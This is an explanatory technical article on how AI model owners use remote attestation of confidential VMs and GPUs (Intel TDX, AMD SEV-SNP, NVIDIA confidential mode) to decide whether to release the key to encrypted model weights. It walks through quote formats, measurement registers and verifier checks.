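# Remote attestation before releasing model weights: checking the CPU and the GPU before handing over the key

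## Background: the parties, the protected machines and signed evidence

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what hardware it has and what software it is running. The proof is a statement signed with a key held inside the computer's processor. AI developers can use remote attestation to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during its training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. To run its model on another company's machine, a developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key. It releases the key only after the machine's CPU (the general-purpose processor) and GPUs (the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic) have produced signed statements that pass a check.

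The more familiar ways of offering a model protect either the developer's weights or the customer's data, but not both. A developer that serves its model from its own cloud keeps the weights, but its customers must send their data out. Customers can keep their data on their own machines if the developer publishes the weights, but then anyone can copy the model. The GPU maker NVIDIA draws this comparison in the introduction to its reference design for running proprietary models on customers' machines, last updated in June 2026, and presents attested hardware as the option that protects both sides. NVIDIA sells that hardware, and its claim depends on assumptions that exclude several kinds of attack. Companies are still adopting the approach. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, which use it to protect proprietary weights in customers' own data centres.

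### Three parties with reasons for distrust

The model owner is usually the organisation that trained the model or adapted a base model with its own data. The operator runs the machine and may be a cloud provider or a company with its own servers. The user supplies the prompts, files or records that the model processes.

The model owner fears that an administrator will copy the weights, either from the disk or from memory while the model runs. The user fears that the same administrator will read the prompts, and that the model owner's software, which handles them, will store or leak them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the operator's concern, which is that the software it hosts may be harmful and try to break into the rest of the machine. Ordinary virtualization, which lets one physical computer host several isolated virtual machines,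 largely addresses the operator's concern. It doesn't protect the model owner or the user, because the host can still read what is inside each virtual machine.

When a bank or hospital runs a model in its own data centre, it is both the operator and the user. This removes the conflict between those two roles, but it worsens the conflict between the organisation and the model owner, because the owner distrusts the organisation that now has the machine in its own building.

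The parties can still trust each other for some things. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model owner must rely on the operator to launch the machine correctly and keep it running, but never gives the operator readable weights or keys. The user's organisation relies on the model owner to define the approved software, but gives the model owner no access to stored data or operational logs.

### Why the weights have to be readable somewhere

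Running a model on an input, or inference, consists largely of multiplying the input's numbers by the weights, layer after layer, and the processor needs the actual values to do it. Encryption works well for data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a network because nobody has to compute with the data in the meantime, but data in use is harder to protect. Homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes for computing directly on encrypted numbers, would solve this in principle. However, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judged such schemes too immature for inference at the scale and speed that real services need. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, likewise starts from the fact that code and data must end up in plaintext in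 the GPU's own memory.

Confidential computing leaves this unchanged and is meant to control who can reach the plaintext. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can access readable weights, prompts, responses or intermediate results to be inside the boundary that attestation covers.

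### Protected CPUs and GPUs

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the program that creates and runs virtual machines) can read all their memory. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's operator and system software. Software inside it works on plaintext, and the processor encrypts the data again before writing it to main memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The hardware also disables debugging tools that could pause the software or trace what it does.

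A confidential VM is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor gives each confidential VM its own temporary encryption key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts and decrypts everything that passes between the chip and the VM's private memory. The host can still create, pause and destroy the VM. It also loads the firmware, bootloader and kernel (the core of the operating system) that start the VM, so a well-isolated VM may still contain the attacker's software. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, therefore tell kernel developers to treat all the software the host loads as untrusted until attestation establishes that it is genuine.

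A confidential VM's protection ends at the CPU. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, and an attacker can tap or alter the traffic on PCIe, the link between the two. NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential mode with the H100 to address this. When an H100 starts in this mode, its firmware wipes the chip's memory and sets up a hardware firewall against the host. The mode also disables the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is computing.

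The CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the VM's private memory, so data must pass through a shared area of memory called the bounce buffer. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, encrypts each batch of data and places it in the buffer. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it behind its own firewall. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster route for the newer Blackwell chips, in which the link hardware encrypts the data and no bounce buffer is needed, provided that the CPU supports it. The weights are unencrypted in the H100's own memory. NVIDIA considers that memory, which shares a package with the processor, safe from everyday physical attack tools.

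Gu and colleagues write that the GPU mode "cannot operate independently" of a confidential VM. It needs one because the driver, which runs inside the VM, handles the weights in plaintext before encrypting them for the GPU. The driver also negotiates the session keys for the link, and the VM has full power to configure the GPU. In an ordinary VM, the host could read the weights or the session keys from memory, so encrypting the link would not protect them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch an alternative in which only the AI chip can obtain the key. The CPU would pass along ciphertext it cannot decrypt, so it would need no TEE. NVIDIA's design has a TEE on each side of the link, so a model owner has two kinds of device to check.

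### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration that a device records about itself. A reference value is a measurement known in advance to be good, such as the hash of a firmware version that the manufacturer published.

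A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and detect any later change to the text. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The key that signed a certificate can have its own certificate, forming a chain that ends at a root key the checking party already trusts. NVIDIA, for example, burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A customer can check this certificate against NVIDIA's certificate authority and ask NVIDIA whether it has revoked the certificate.

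A nonce is a fresh random number that the checking party sends and the signed answer must include, so an attacker cannot replay an old answer. It shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements in the answer may be much older, because many devices take them only once, at start-up.

A device can use these pieces to produce evidence, the signed statement about itself that attestation relies on. Intel calls this statement a quote, while AMD and NVIDIA call it a report.

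### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the vocabulary that most of the field now uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy, and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on the result. The manufacturer issues an endorsement, typically a certificate, vouching that the attester can keep its signing key safe and measure itself correctly.

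One of the RFC's use cases is a service that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, once attestation succeeds. Here the relying party is the model owner or its key broker, the service that holds the decryption key and releases it when the evidence satisfies the owner's policy.

The RFC separates the verifier's judgement from the relying party's because a verifier can establish that a machine is genuine and runs known software, but the relying party must still decide whether that machine should have the weights. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that admits only its own laptops to its network and turns away other healthy laptops from the same maker. A model owner can fill both roles by running its own verifier, or it can forward evidence to services that NVIDIA and Intel operate.

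In the RFC's terms, a server with a confidential VM and several GPUs is a composite device. Each part attests for itself, and a lead attester gathers the evidence and passes it on. The RFC's example is a large network router in which every slot produces its own evidence but only the main slot communicates with the verifier. In an AI server, software inside the confidential VM acts as the lead attester. Composite attestation is a single appraisal that covers the CPU, the guest software and every attached GPU. It needs binding, which is cryptographic proof that the pieces of evidence, and the key that will receive the secret, belong to the same machine and session. Without binding, an operator could combine a good CPU report from one server with a good GPU report from another.

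### From encrypted file to running model

The whole path, in the order that NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives it, comes to about six steps.

1. The model owner builds and signs the software image for the confidential VM, encrypts the weights, and writes the policy for releasing the key. The key and the policy go to the key broker.
2. The operator switches the GPUs to confidential mode and launches the confidential VM from the owner's image. The encrypted weights can sit on any disk or network store that the VM can reach.
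3. The verifier sends a nonce. A small program inside the VM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPUs, along with measurements of the guest software, all tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against its reference values and policy. Old evidence, unexpected firmware or a GPU in the wrong mode leads to a refusal.
5. The key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the VM over a secure channel. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the evidence contains a temporary public key, and the broker encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the private half, inside the VM, can open it.
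6. Software in the VM decrypts the weights in protected memory, the driver moves them to the GPU, and the service starts to take requests.

If the process stops at the fourth step, the operator has a large file that it cannot read.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model states what the designers assume an attacker can and cannot do. The usual one for confidential computing assumes the attacker controls the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, along with the network and storage. Gu and colleagues extend this to the GPU. Their attacker can record and alter traffic on the link, rewrite the GPU's firmware, move a GPU from one VM to another, or remove it from the machine. These threats matter even if the operator isn't malicious, because host software is large and offers many ways in, and an outsider who breaks into it gains the same powers.

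Denial of service is out of scope. The host controls processor time, memory and network access, and it can withhold them or cut the power at any time. A model owner can accept this because a machine that is switched off leaks no weights, but an outage may be a bigger problem for a user who depends on the service.

Other exclusions are more serious for the model owner. NVIDIA's threat model excludes flaws in the inference software inside the VM, a corrupt administrator of the key-release service, side channels (indirect leaks through, for example, timing) and physical attacks. The sources differ on the last two. Reshetova and Bilbao count side channels as part of the attack surface that a guest kernel faces. Nertney and Mandakolathur claim protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as a probe inserted on the PCIe or memory bus, and exclude only sophisticated ones, whereas NVIDIA excludes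 all physical attacks. The difference over physical attacks matters most when the machine is on the premises of the party that the model owner distrusts.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the host's software from the TCB but leaves the processors, their firmware and the software inside the VM. The Swiss government's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, notes that users of a TEE must therefore trust the hardware supplier. For an NVIDIA GPU attached to a confidential VM, that means trusting NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD.

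## Why encrypted weights still need attestation

Encryption lets a model owner guard a small key instead of a large file. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, while the key that decrypts them is typically 32 bytes long. A thief with the encrypted file but not the key cannot run the model, so the owner can leave the file on a disk it doesn't control, as long as it controls who can get the key.

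The operator's machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the owner can't withhold the key. Encryption doesn't help the owner decide whether that machine should have the key, because decryption works equally well on a protected machine and on one whose administrator is copying the memory.

### What a login establishes

The usual way to control a key is to make the requester log in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels. Security Level 2 (SL2) should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. It requires the owner to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit strength, keep the keys in a key management system, and require a password or an authentication device to use the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that such a system changes the condition for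 decrypting the weights from "knowing the key" to "having authorization".

A login identifies an account, but the computer behind it may be under someone else's control. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, in which an attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, installed a keylogger, and used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. Cloud accounts are open to similar abuse. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key's policy to let itself decrypt them.

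A malicious operator doesn't need to steal an account as those attackers did, because it is a customer with valid credentials and the owner wants its machine to run the model. The login succeeds, and the key goes to the machine even though the owner has only the operator's word about the machine's condition.

Attestation fills that gap with evidence about the machine itself. The owner still needs logins and must restrict who can edit the broker's policy, since anyone who can edit it can delete the attestation requirement.

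### Encryption at rest, in transit and in memory

Disk encryption protects the weights from anyone who steals the disk or breaks into the storage service, but not from the operator running the server. The operator can't read the encrypted disk without the key, but it can start the server as agreed and wait for the key to arrive. When the server's software decrypts the weights to load them, an administrator who controls the operating system can copy the plaintext.

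Encryption in transit has a similar gap. TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, encrypts data between two programs and uses a certificate to show that the receiving program controls a particular name, such as a company's web address. If that program runs on the operator's server, TLS protects the key in transit but still delivers it to the operator.

Memory encryption is meant to keep the operator out, but the operator chooses which kind of VM to start. Suppose the contract calls for a confidential VM and the operator starts an ordinary one from the same software image. The software requests the key, decrypts the weights and answers users normally, while the hypervisor reads its memory. The owner sees no difference from outside. The software can't reliably detect the deception from inside either, because the hypervisor can intercept the instruction programs use to check the processor's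 features and return a false answer.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical guide to AMD's confidential VMs, describes what an attacker could do if there were no attestation. A dishonest host could leave encryption off and lie about it, tamper with the owner's software before starting it, or substitute a look-alike program.

A subtler trick uses a genuine confidential VM in debug mode, a setting that lets developers inspect the software inside. The processor still encrypts the memory, but the host can monitor what the VM is doing. AMD's signed report includes the debug setting, and Asad and colleagues say debug mode must be off in production. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can decrypt the weights in a debug-mode enclave can probably also decrypt them outside a TEE.

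Even if a machine does encrypt its memory, that may provide little assurance. AMD has released four generations of memory encryption, and Asad and colleagues describe the gaps in each.

| AMD feature | What the hardware protects | What host software can still do |
|---|---|---|
| SME | Main memory, with one key for the whole machine | Read the plaintext, because the hardware decrypts memory for any software with access to it |
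| SEV | Each VM's memory, with a separate key | Read and change the VM's registers each time the VM pauses |
| SEV-ES | Each VM's memory and its saved registers | Restore old memory contents, corrupt them, or change which page the VM sees at an address |
| SEV-SNP | The same, with a hardware check on who owns each page | Stop the VM, and learn something from its timing and memory access patterns |

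A processor's registers hold the values it is working on, which can include parts of a decryption key. An operator that uses only SME can truthfully advertise encrypted memory and still read every weight. A valid SEV-SNP report with the debug setting off shows the owner that the VM has the protections in the last row.

### Whether attestation matters more

Encrypting the weights does very little to stop a malicious operator without attestation. Attestation is just as ineffective if the weights are in plaintext on the operator's disk, because the operator can copy them without ever asking for a key.

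Encryption alone protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, breaks into a storage account or eavesdrops on the network, so it is more useful than attestation against these attackers. It may have to keep working for years, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may steal encrypted weights and store them until they can obtain the key or break the cipher. Once an attacker has a copy, refusing to release the key to an unsafe machine protects the weights only while the cipher remains unbroken and the key stays secret elsewhere.

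Attestation depends on encryption. AMD's processors contain a separate security processor that keeps an encrypted record for each confidential VM, including its memory key, its policy and the measurement of its starting software. The hardware stops the host from changing this record. An attacker who defeated those protections could tamper with the measurement before the security processor signed it. Intel machines depend on encryption more directly, because a protected program signs the quotes and memory encryption helps keep its signing key secret. Researchers have extracted signing secrets from some processors, and an attacker with a stolen signing key can forge evidence for a machine that has no protection.

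Another objection is that attestation doesn't show whether the approved software is safe. A measurement only identifies code, so a program with a hidden back door still produces valid evidence. Asad and colleagues write that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but the verifier has to know from elsewhere whether to trust that code. If the owner approves a program that leaks weights, attestation will confirm that it is running.

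Attestation matters more than encryption only as the next protection to add. Encrypting files and network traffic is routine. RAND includes best-effort encryption of weights even at SL1, its lowest security level, and its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. An owner about to send its weights to another company's machine has probably encrypted them already. It gains much more from checking the machine than from choosing a stronger cipher, though it needs both encryption and attestation.

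### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers, so the weights would never need to be decrypted on the operator's machine. Even an operator who tampered with the machine would not see the weights.

This kind of encryption produces encrypted results, so the owner, or a service it trusts, would have to use the secret key to decrypt the result of every request. The encryption also doesn't prove by itself that the operator ran the right calculation.

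Speed is the more immediate obstacle. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for large-scale inference, but they gave no figures for the speed gap. Designs from 2026 still assume computation on plaintext. The March draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) states that sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation, and NVIDIA's reference design, last updated in June, decrypts the weights inside attested hardware. Neither group measured homomorphic schemes, so their choices are only indirect evidence of how mature those schemes are. Still, these choices suggest that people building systems to protect weights in 2026 didn't yet see homomorphic encryption as a substitute for a TEE.

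### What SL4 and SL5 ask for

RAND brings in confidential computing at SL4, the level that should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. It sets three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only signed code that the owner has specified and audited in advance, and this code outputs nothing except the model's responses.

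RAND added the words "when available" because confidential computing on GPUs was still new in 2024 and the existing versions didn't protect against physical attacks. It included the measure anyway because its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. They agreed far less on other questions at this level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

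An owner far from the machine needs attestation to confirm RAND's condition about code, though RAND's passage on these conditions doesn't mention attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take the condition about keys to mean that the key service itself must run inside the TEE, which is stricter than ordinary key release. Attestation can identify the model of chip but can't establish how well it resists physical attack, which the owner has to learn from the manufacturer or from independent tests.

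SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND offers two ways to store weights at that level. One is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month. The other is a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without revealing them. The device would hold the weights and allow inference and fine-tuning, but it could not output the weights. RAND expected every production deployment at SL5, including those on customers' premises, to use such devices. It knew of no existing example, and it judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

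A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaves these requirements in place. It renames the weight levels as WSL1 to WSL5 and adds a parallel set for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The report describes the new levels as an extension of the 2024 framework.

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It takes the term SL5 from RAND but is much more explicit than RAND about attestation. It requires AI chips that handle the most sensitive models to be able to prove their identity and configuration, so that whoever supplies data can check that the chip is legitimate and has authorised firmware before sending anything sensitive. The draft also requires encryption on the links between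 chips and along the whole path from the data's origin to the chip.

### Owners with their own data centres

An owner that runs its own data centre has other ways to prevent theft. It can disconnect the machines from outside networks, require two authorised people to be present in sensitive areas, and physically limit how fast data can leave. In RAND's example, a server that can output 400 kilobytes an hour would take about 285 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. A thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises owners to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, copying would still take more than 28 years.

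Thiergart and colleagues treat an output limit as the hard cap on theft when other defences fail. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

These controls are a good reason for an owner to rely less on attestation at its own site, but the owner can't count on them for a machine in a customer's building, where the party under suspicion controls the doors and the cables. Thiergart and colleagues require attestation even at the owner's own site, because an attacker may have taken over the host software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that private firms can't reach SL5 alone, because they would need secure locations and counterintelligence support from government and have too little incentive to pay for security that mostly benefits the rest of society.

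Current chips also fall short of the draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to block the host by itself, whatever the host's software does. They note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a TEE in the CPU.

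## What the CPU signs

NVIDIA's GPUs depend on a TEE in the CPU, so a model owner begins with the CPU's evidence. On an Intel machine this is a quote, a file of a few kilobytes describing one confidential VM and the processor under it. Intel (2023) defines the format in the specification for its quoting and verification libraries. Version 4 of the format has a 48-byte header, a 584-byte body and a signature with the certificates needed to check it. These are the main fields in the body:

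| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Security version numbers of the TDX components |
| MRSEAM | 48 bytes | Hash of the TDX module |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 bytes | The VM's settings, including debug mode |
| XFAM | 8 bytes | Extended processor features the VM may use |
| MRTD | 48 bytes | Hash of the VM's initial contents |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 bytes each | Running hashes of what the VM loads later |
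| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Data that software inside the VM supplies |

The TDX module is Intel software that runs in a protected processor mode and keeps the hypervisor out of confidential VMs, so a verifier needs the module's hash as well as the hashes of the guest's software.

### Measuring the VM as it starts

MRTD covers what the host loads into the VM's private memory before the VM runs. This is usually the virtual firmware, a small program that does the job of a PC's start-up firmware. The value is fixed once the VM starts.

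The firmware then loads a kernel, and the kernel loads everything else. The four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record these later stages. Software in the VM can't write a value into them directly. It can only ask the TDX module to extend a register, using this rule:

`RTMR := SHA-384(RTMR || digest)`

The digest is the hash of the new item, and the two bars mean that the module appends the digest to the old register value before hashing the result. SHA-384 always produces 48 bytes, so one register can cover any number of items. Guest firmware uses Intel's *Rtmr.c* routine for this step.

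The final value depends on every item and the order they arrived in. Software can add to a register but can't remove an earlier entry. A verifier can't recover the items from the register, so the firmware keeps a log of what it measured. The verifier replays the log through the same rule and compares the result with the signed register. If someone has altered the log, the two values differ.

By convention, the virtual firmware extends RTMR0 and RTMR1, and the operating system and later software extend RTMR2 and RTMR3. Firmware vendors differ in what they record, so Intel advises verifiers to ask the firmware vendor about RTMR0 and RTMR1, the operating system vendor about RTMR2, and the workload owner about RTMR3.

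### Settings, versions and REPORTDATA

The lowest eight bits of TDATTRIBUTES are reserved for debugging. Intel has defined one of them so far, which turns on debug mode and gives the host access to the VM. Intel advises against sending production secrets to a VM with any of the eight set. Other bits affect security less directly. One controls what happens when the VM touches a memory page it hasn't yet accepted, and Linux requires a particular setting for it.

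The quote also omits some of the settings the host chooses when it creates a VM, which are listed in a table in Intel's TDX module specification (2025). The quote includes the attributes and the XFAM mask, but not the host's choices about which processor features the VM sees or what some of the VM's control registers contain. Guest software has to treat those values as untrusted.

A security version number is a counter that Intel raises when it fixes a security problem in a component. An update that only adds features may leave the number unchanged. TEE_TCB_SVN can hold 16 of these counters, one byte each, and the first two bytes give the version of the TDX module, according to the IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024). The verifier compares the counters with a list that Intel publishes.

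REPORTDATA is the only part of the body that software running in the VM can set freely. Its 64 bytes can hold the verifier's nonce or the temporary public key that the key broker will use to encrypt the model key. To include more data, the software hashes it all together and puts the hash in the field. A VM can commit to evidence from its GPUs in the same way. The quote protects REPORTDATA from changes but doesn't hide it, so the field is not suitable for secrets.

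### From the quote to Intel's root key

To get a quote, software in the VM passes its 64 bytes to the TDX module and requests a TD Report. The module gathers the VM's measurements, and a processor instruction adds the measurement of the module itself. The hardware then attaches a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Only a protected program on the same machine can check that code, so a remote model owner cannot verify the TD Report directly.

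The Quoting Enclave turns the TD Report into something the owner can check. Intel wrote and signed this program, which runs under SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole VMs. TDX VMs can't run SGX programs, so the operator has to run the Quoting Enclave outside the VM. The enclave checks the report's authentication code to confirm that the report came from the same machine, then signs the report's contents with its attestation key.

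The Quoting Enclave generated the attestation key itself, so a second Intel enclave has to certify it. The Quoting Enclave sends this second program a statement of its own identity together with a hash of the attestation key's public half. The second enclave confirms that the statement came from the same machine and signs it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The PCK is unique to the processor or platform and to its patch level, and the second enclave is the only one that can derive it. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK's public half. From top to bottom, the chain is:

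Intel's root key → an intermediate Intel key → the PCK → the attestation key → the quote

Intel certifies a particular PCK based on the operator's registration of the machine. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that the machine's firmware prepares a manifest that describes all its processors and contains the platform's keys in encrypted form. Intel's registration service uses the manifest to recognise genuine processors. The operator must register again after adding or swapping a CPU. Everything below the PCK depends on it staying secret, because anyone who stole it could certify their own attestation key.

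Intel plans to retire the Quoting Enclave. Xu (2026), in *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*, proposed changes to Linux that would let the TDX module produce quotes without a separate service. The new quotes would follow DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard framework for layering evidence, and would include all the certificates a verifier needs, which makes them much larger. In a related patch, *virt* (2026), Sathyanarayanan enlarges the guest's quote buffer to 128 kilobytes. SGX-based quotes typically take up less than 8 kilobytes.

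### AMD's report

AMD's chips don't need a quoting program because the chip's security processor signs the report directly. The VM sends its request over an encrypted channel that the host can't read or change, and gets back about a kilobyte of signed data.

The report's main measurement is the launch digest, which the security processor computes as the host loads the VM's first memory pages. Asad and colleagues describe a rule much like Intel's extend rule. For each page, the processor hashes the old digest together with the hash of the page, its address in the VM, its type and its access permissions. The same code loaded at a different address, or in a different order, therefore gives a different digest.

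How much the digest covers depends on how the VM starts. In a direct boot, the host loads the firmware, the kernel, its command line and the initial file system together, and the digest covers them all, along with the processor's starting state. The digest doesn't cover disks the VM mounts or code it downloads later. AMD's report has no counterpart to the RTMRs, so an owner who wants evidence about later stages must get it some other way.

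The guest policy is a group of settings fixed at launch. One allows debugging. Another requires ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host from seeing even the encrypted contents of memory, and a third forbids the host from moving the VM's pages. A separate field describes the platform, including whether it completed a start-up check for hidden aliases, which are different memory addresses that map to the same location. The VM fills a 64-byte REPORT_DATA field, which serves the same purposes as Intel's.

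The signing key is normally the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The chip derives it from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon and from the versions of its firmware, so a firmware update produces a new key. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK. Some cloud providers don't want customers to identify individual chips, so AMD offers them an alternative key whose certificate omits the chip's identity.

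An owner can also have the chip enforce the launch digest. The owner signs a small file, the Identity Block, containing the expected digest and policy, and the operator supplies it at launch. If either value differs, the security processor will not start the VM. Without this file, a modified VM can run until a verifier rejects its report.

### The verifier's checks

For an Intel quote, the checks run roughly in this order:

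1. **The PCK's certificates.** The verifier follows them up to a copy of Intel's root certificate. This catches software that imitates an Intel processor and signs with keys it made up.
2. **The revocation lists.** These catch a genuine key that Intel has withdrawn.
3. **The signatures and dates on Intel's reference data.** The data include the lists of good patch levels and Quoting Enclaves, and Intel currently sets them to expire after 30 days. This check catches forged or old lists.
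4. **The PCK's signature over the attestation key.** This catches an attestation key that an attacker has substituted.
5. **The Quoting Enclave's measurement.** A modified enclave might sign anything, and this check catches it.
6. **The signature on the quote.** This catches any edit to the body, such as clearing the debug bit after the fact.
7. **The security version numbers.** These catch machines that lack security fixes, though the owner may decide to tolerate some of them for a while.
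8. **The attributes.** These catch a VM in debug mode or with unsafe settings.
9. **MRTD and the RTMRs.** These catch firmware, kernels or other software that the owner didn't approve.
10. **REPORTDATA.** A wrong nonce exposes an old quote, and a wrong key hash exposes an attempt to have the secret encrypted to somebody else's key.

Intel supplies a library that handles the first seven. The library doesn't compare the body of the quote with expected values, so whoever runs the verifier has to do the last three. A developer who stops when the library returns "OK" has learned that some confidential VM is running on a patched Intel machine, but the operator could have put anything in that VM.

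In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed that the library itself could return too little detail for a customer to check a platform's security. Intel rated the flaw as medium severity and released updates.

The checks on an AMD report follow the same pattern, but the certificate chain is shorter. The verifier reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report and downloads the matching certificate from AMD. Asad and colleagues advise building a known copy of AMD's root key into the verifier, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded key with a fake. After checking the signature, the verifier compares the launch digest, policy, platform state, firmware version and REPORT_DATA with the values it expects.

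### A changed kernel

Suppose a model owner approves an image whose firmware makes two entries in RTMR1, the hash of the kernel and then the hash of the kernel's command line. Call these hashes *k* and *c*. The register starts as 48 zero bytes, so the owner can compute its final value in advance:

`A = SHA-384(zeros || k)`

`B = SHA-384(A || c)`

The owner records B as the reference value for RTMR1. The operator then changes a few bytes of the kernel so that it copies decrypted weights into memory the host can read. The kernel's hash is now *k′*, which makes the intermediate value A′ and the final value B′, even though the command line is the same. With invented and shortened values, the verifier's comparison might look like this:

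| Register | Reference value | Value in the quote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 5a1f… | 5a1f… | Match |
| RTMR0 | 90c4… | 90c4… | Match |
| RTMR1 | e72b… | 13d8… | Fail |
| RTMR2 | 4f06… | 4f06… | Match |

The quote comes from a genuine, patched processor. The quote's signature is valid, its nonce is fresh, and debug mode is off. The verifier still rejects the quote because the RTMR1 value is not one it accepts, so the key broker does not release the key.

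The match in RTMR2 is weak evidence because the operating system writes that register, and the altered kernel could enter whatever hashes the owner expects. RTMR1 exposes the change because the firmware recorded the kernel's hash before the kernel ran.

To hide the change, the operator could have the altered kernel extend RTMR1 again to bring it back to B, but this would take an input that makes the hash come out to B, and nobody can feasibly find one. The operator could replace the firmware with a version that records the old hash *k* whichever kernel it loads, but then MRTD would change. Editing the quote would invalidate its signature, and an old quote from the approved kernel would contain the wrong nonce.

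### The virtual TPM

Many operating systems have tools for recording their start-up in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs. A TPM stores these records in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which follow the same extend rule as Intel's RTMRs, and it can sign their values. Cloud providers give VMs a virtual TPM, software that behaves like the chip. On an AMD machine, the virtual TPM can also record the stages after launch, which the processor's own report doesn't cover.

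*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The draft, by staff of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, keeps claims from the TDX quote separate from claims about the guest operating system. The guest claims list the PCRs that the attestation service validated in a TPM quote. They also show whether kernel debugging was enabled and whether the firmware used secure boot, which lets it load only software with an approved signature.

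A virtual TPM's signature is only as trustworthy as the software that produces it. If that software runs on the host, the operator can fill the registers with any values, so the owner still has to trust the operator.

Asad and colleagues describe a safer arrangement for AMD machines. A small program called the Secure VM Service Module runs inside the confidential VM at a higher hardware privilege level than the operating system, and it can host the virtual TPM. The operating system can't read or alter the module's memory. The launch digest covers the module's code, so AMD's signature shows which TPM software the machine loaded. The owner still has to trust whoever wrote that software, and needs its expected measurement as well as the operating system's.

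On Azure, an owner who relies on the guest claims is trusting Microsoft's TPM as well as Intel's hardware. Intel's signature supports those claims only if the quote's measurements cover the TPM software and the TPM's signing key is tied to the same VM, for example by a hash in REPORTDATA. Kostal and colleagues include an optional field that records whether the verifier could prove that all the parts belong together (true, false or unknown). An owner has good reason to treat "unknown" like "false" and withhold the key.

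### What a valid quote leaves out

Even if every register is correct, the owner knows only what the VM loaded and recorded. An attacker may later exploit a flaw in the approved kernel, and the registers may not change. A break-in before the VM requests its report can do more damage. Asad and colleagues note that the attacker can then make the VM commit to a key that the attacker controls. The key broker would encrypt the model key for the attacker even though every value it checked was correct.

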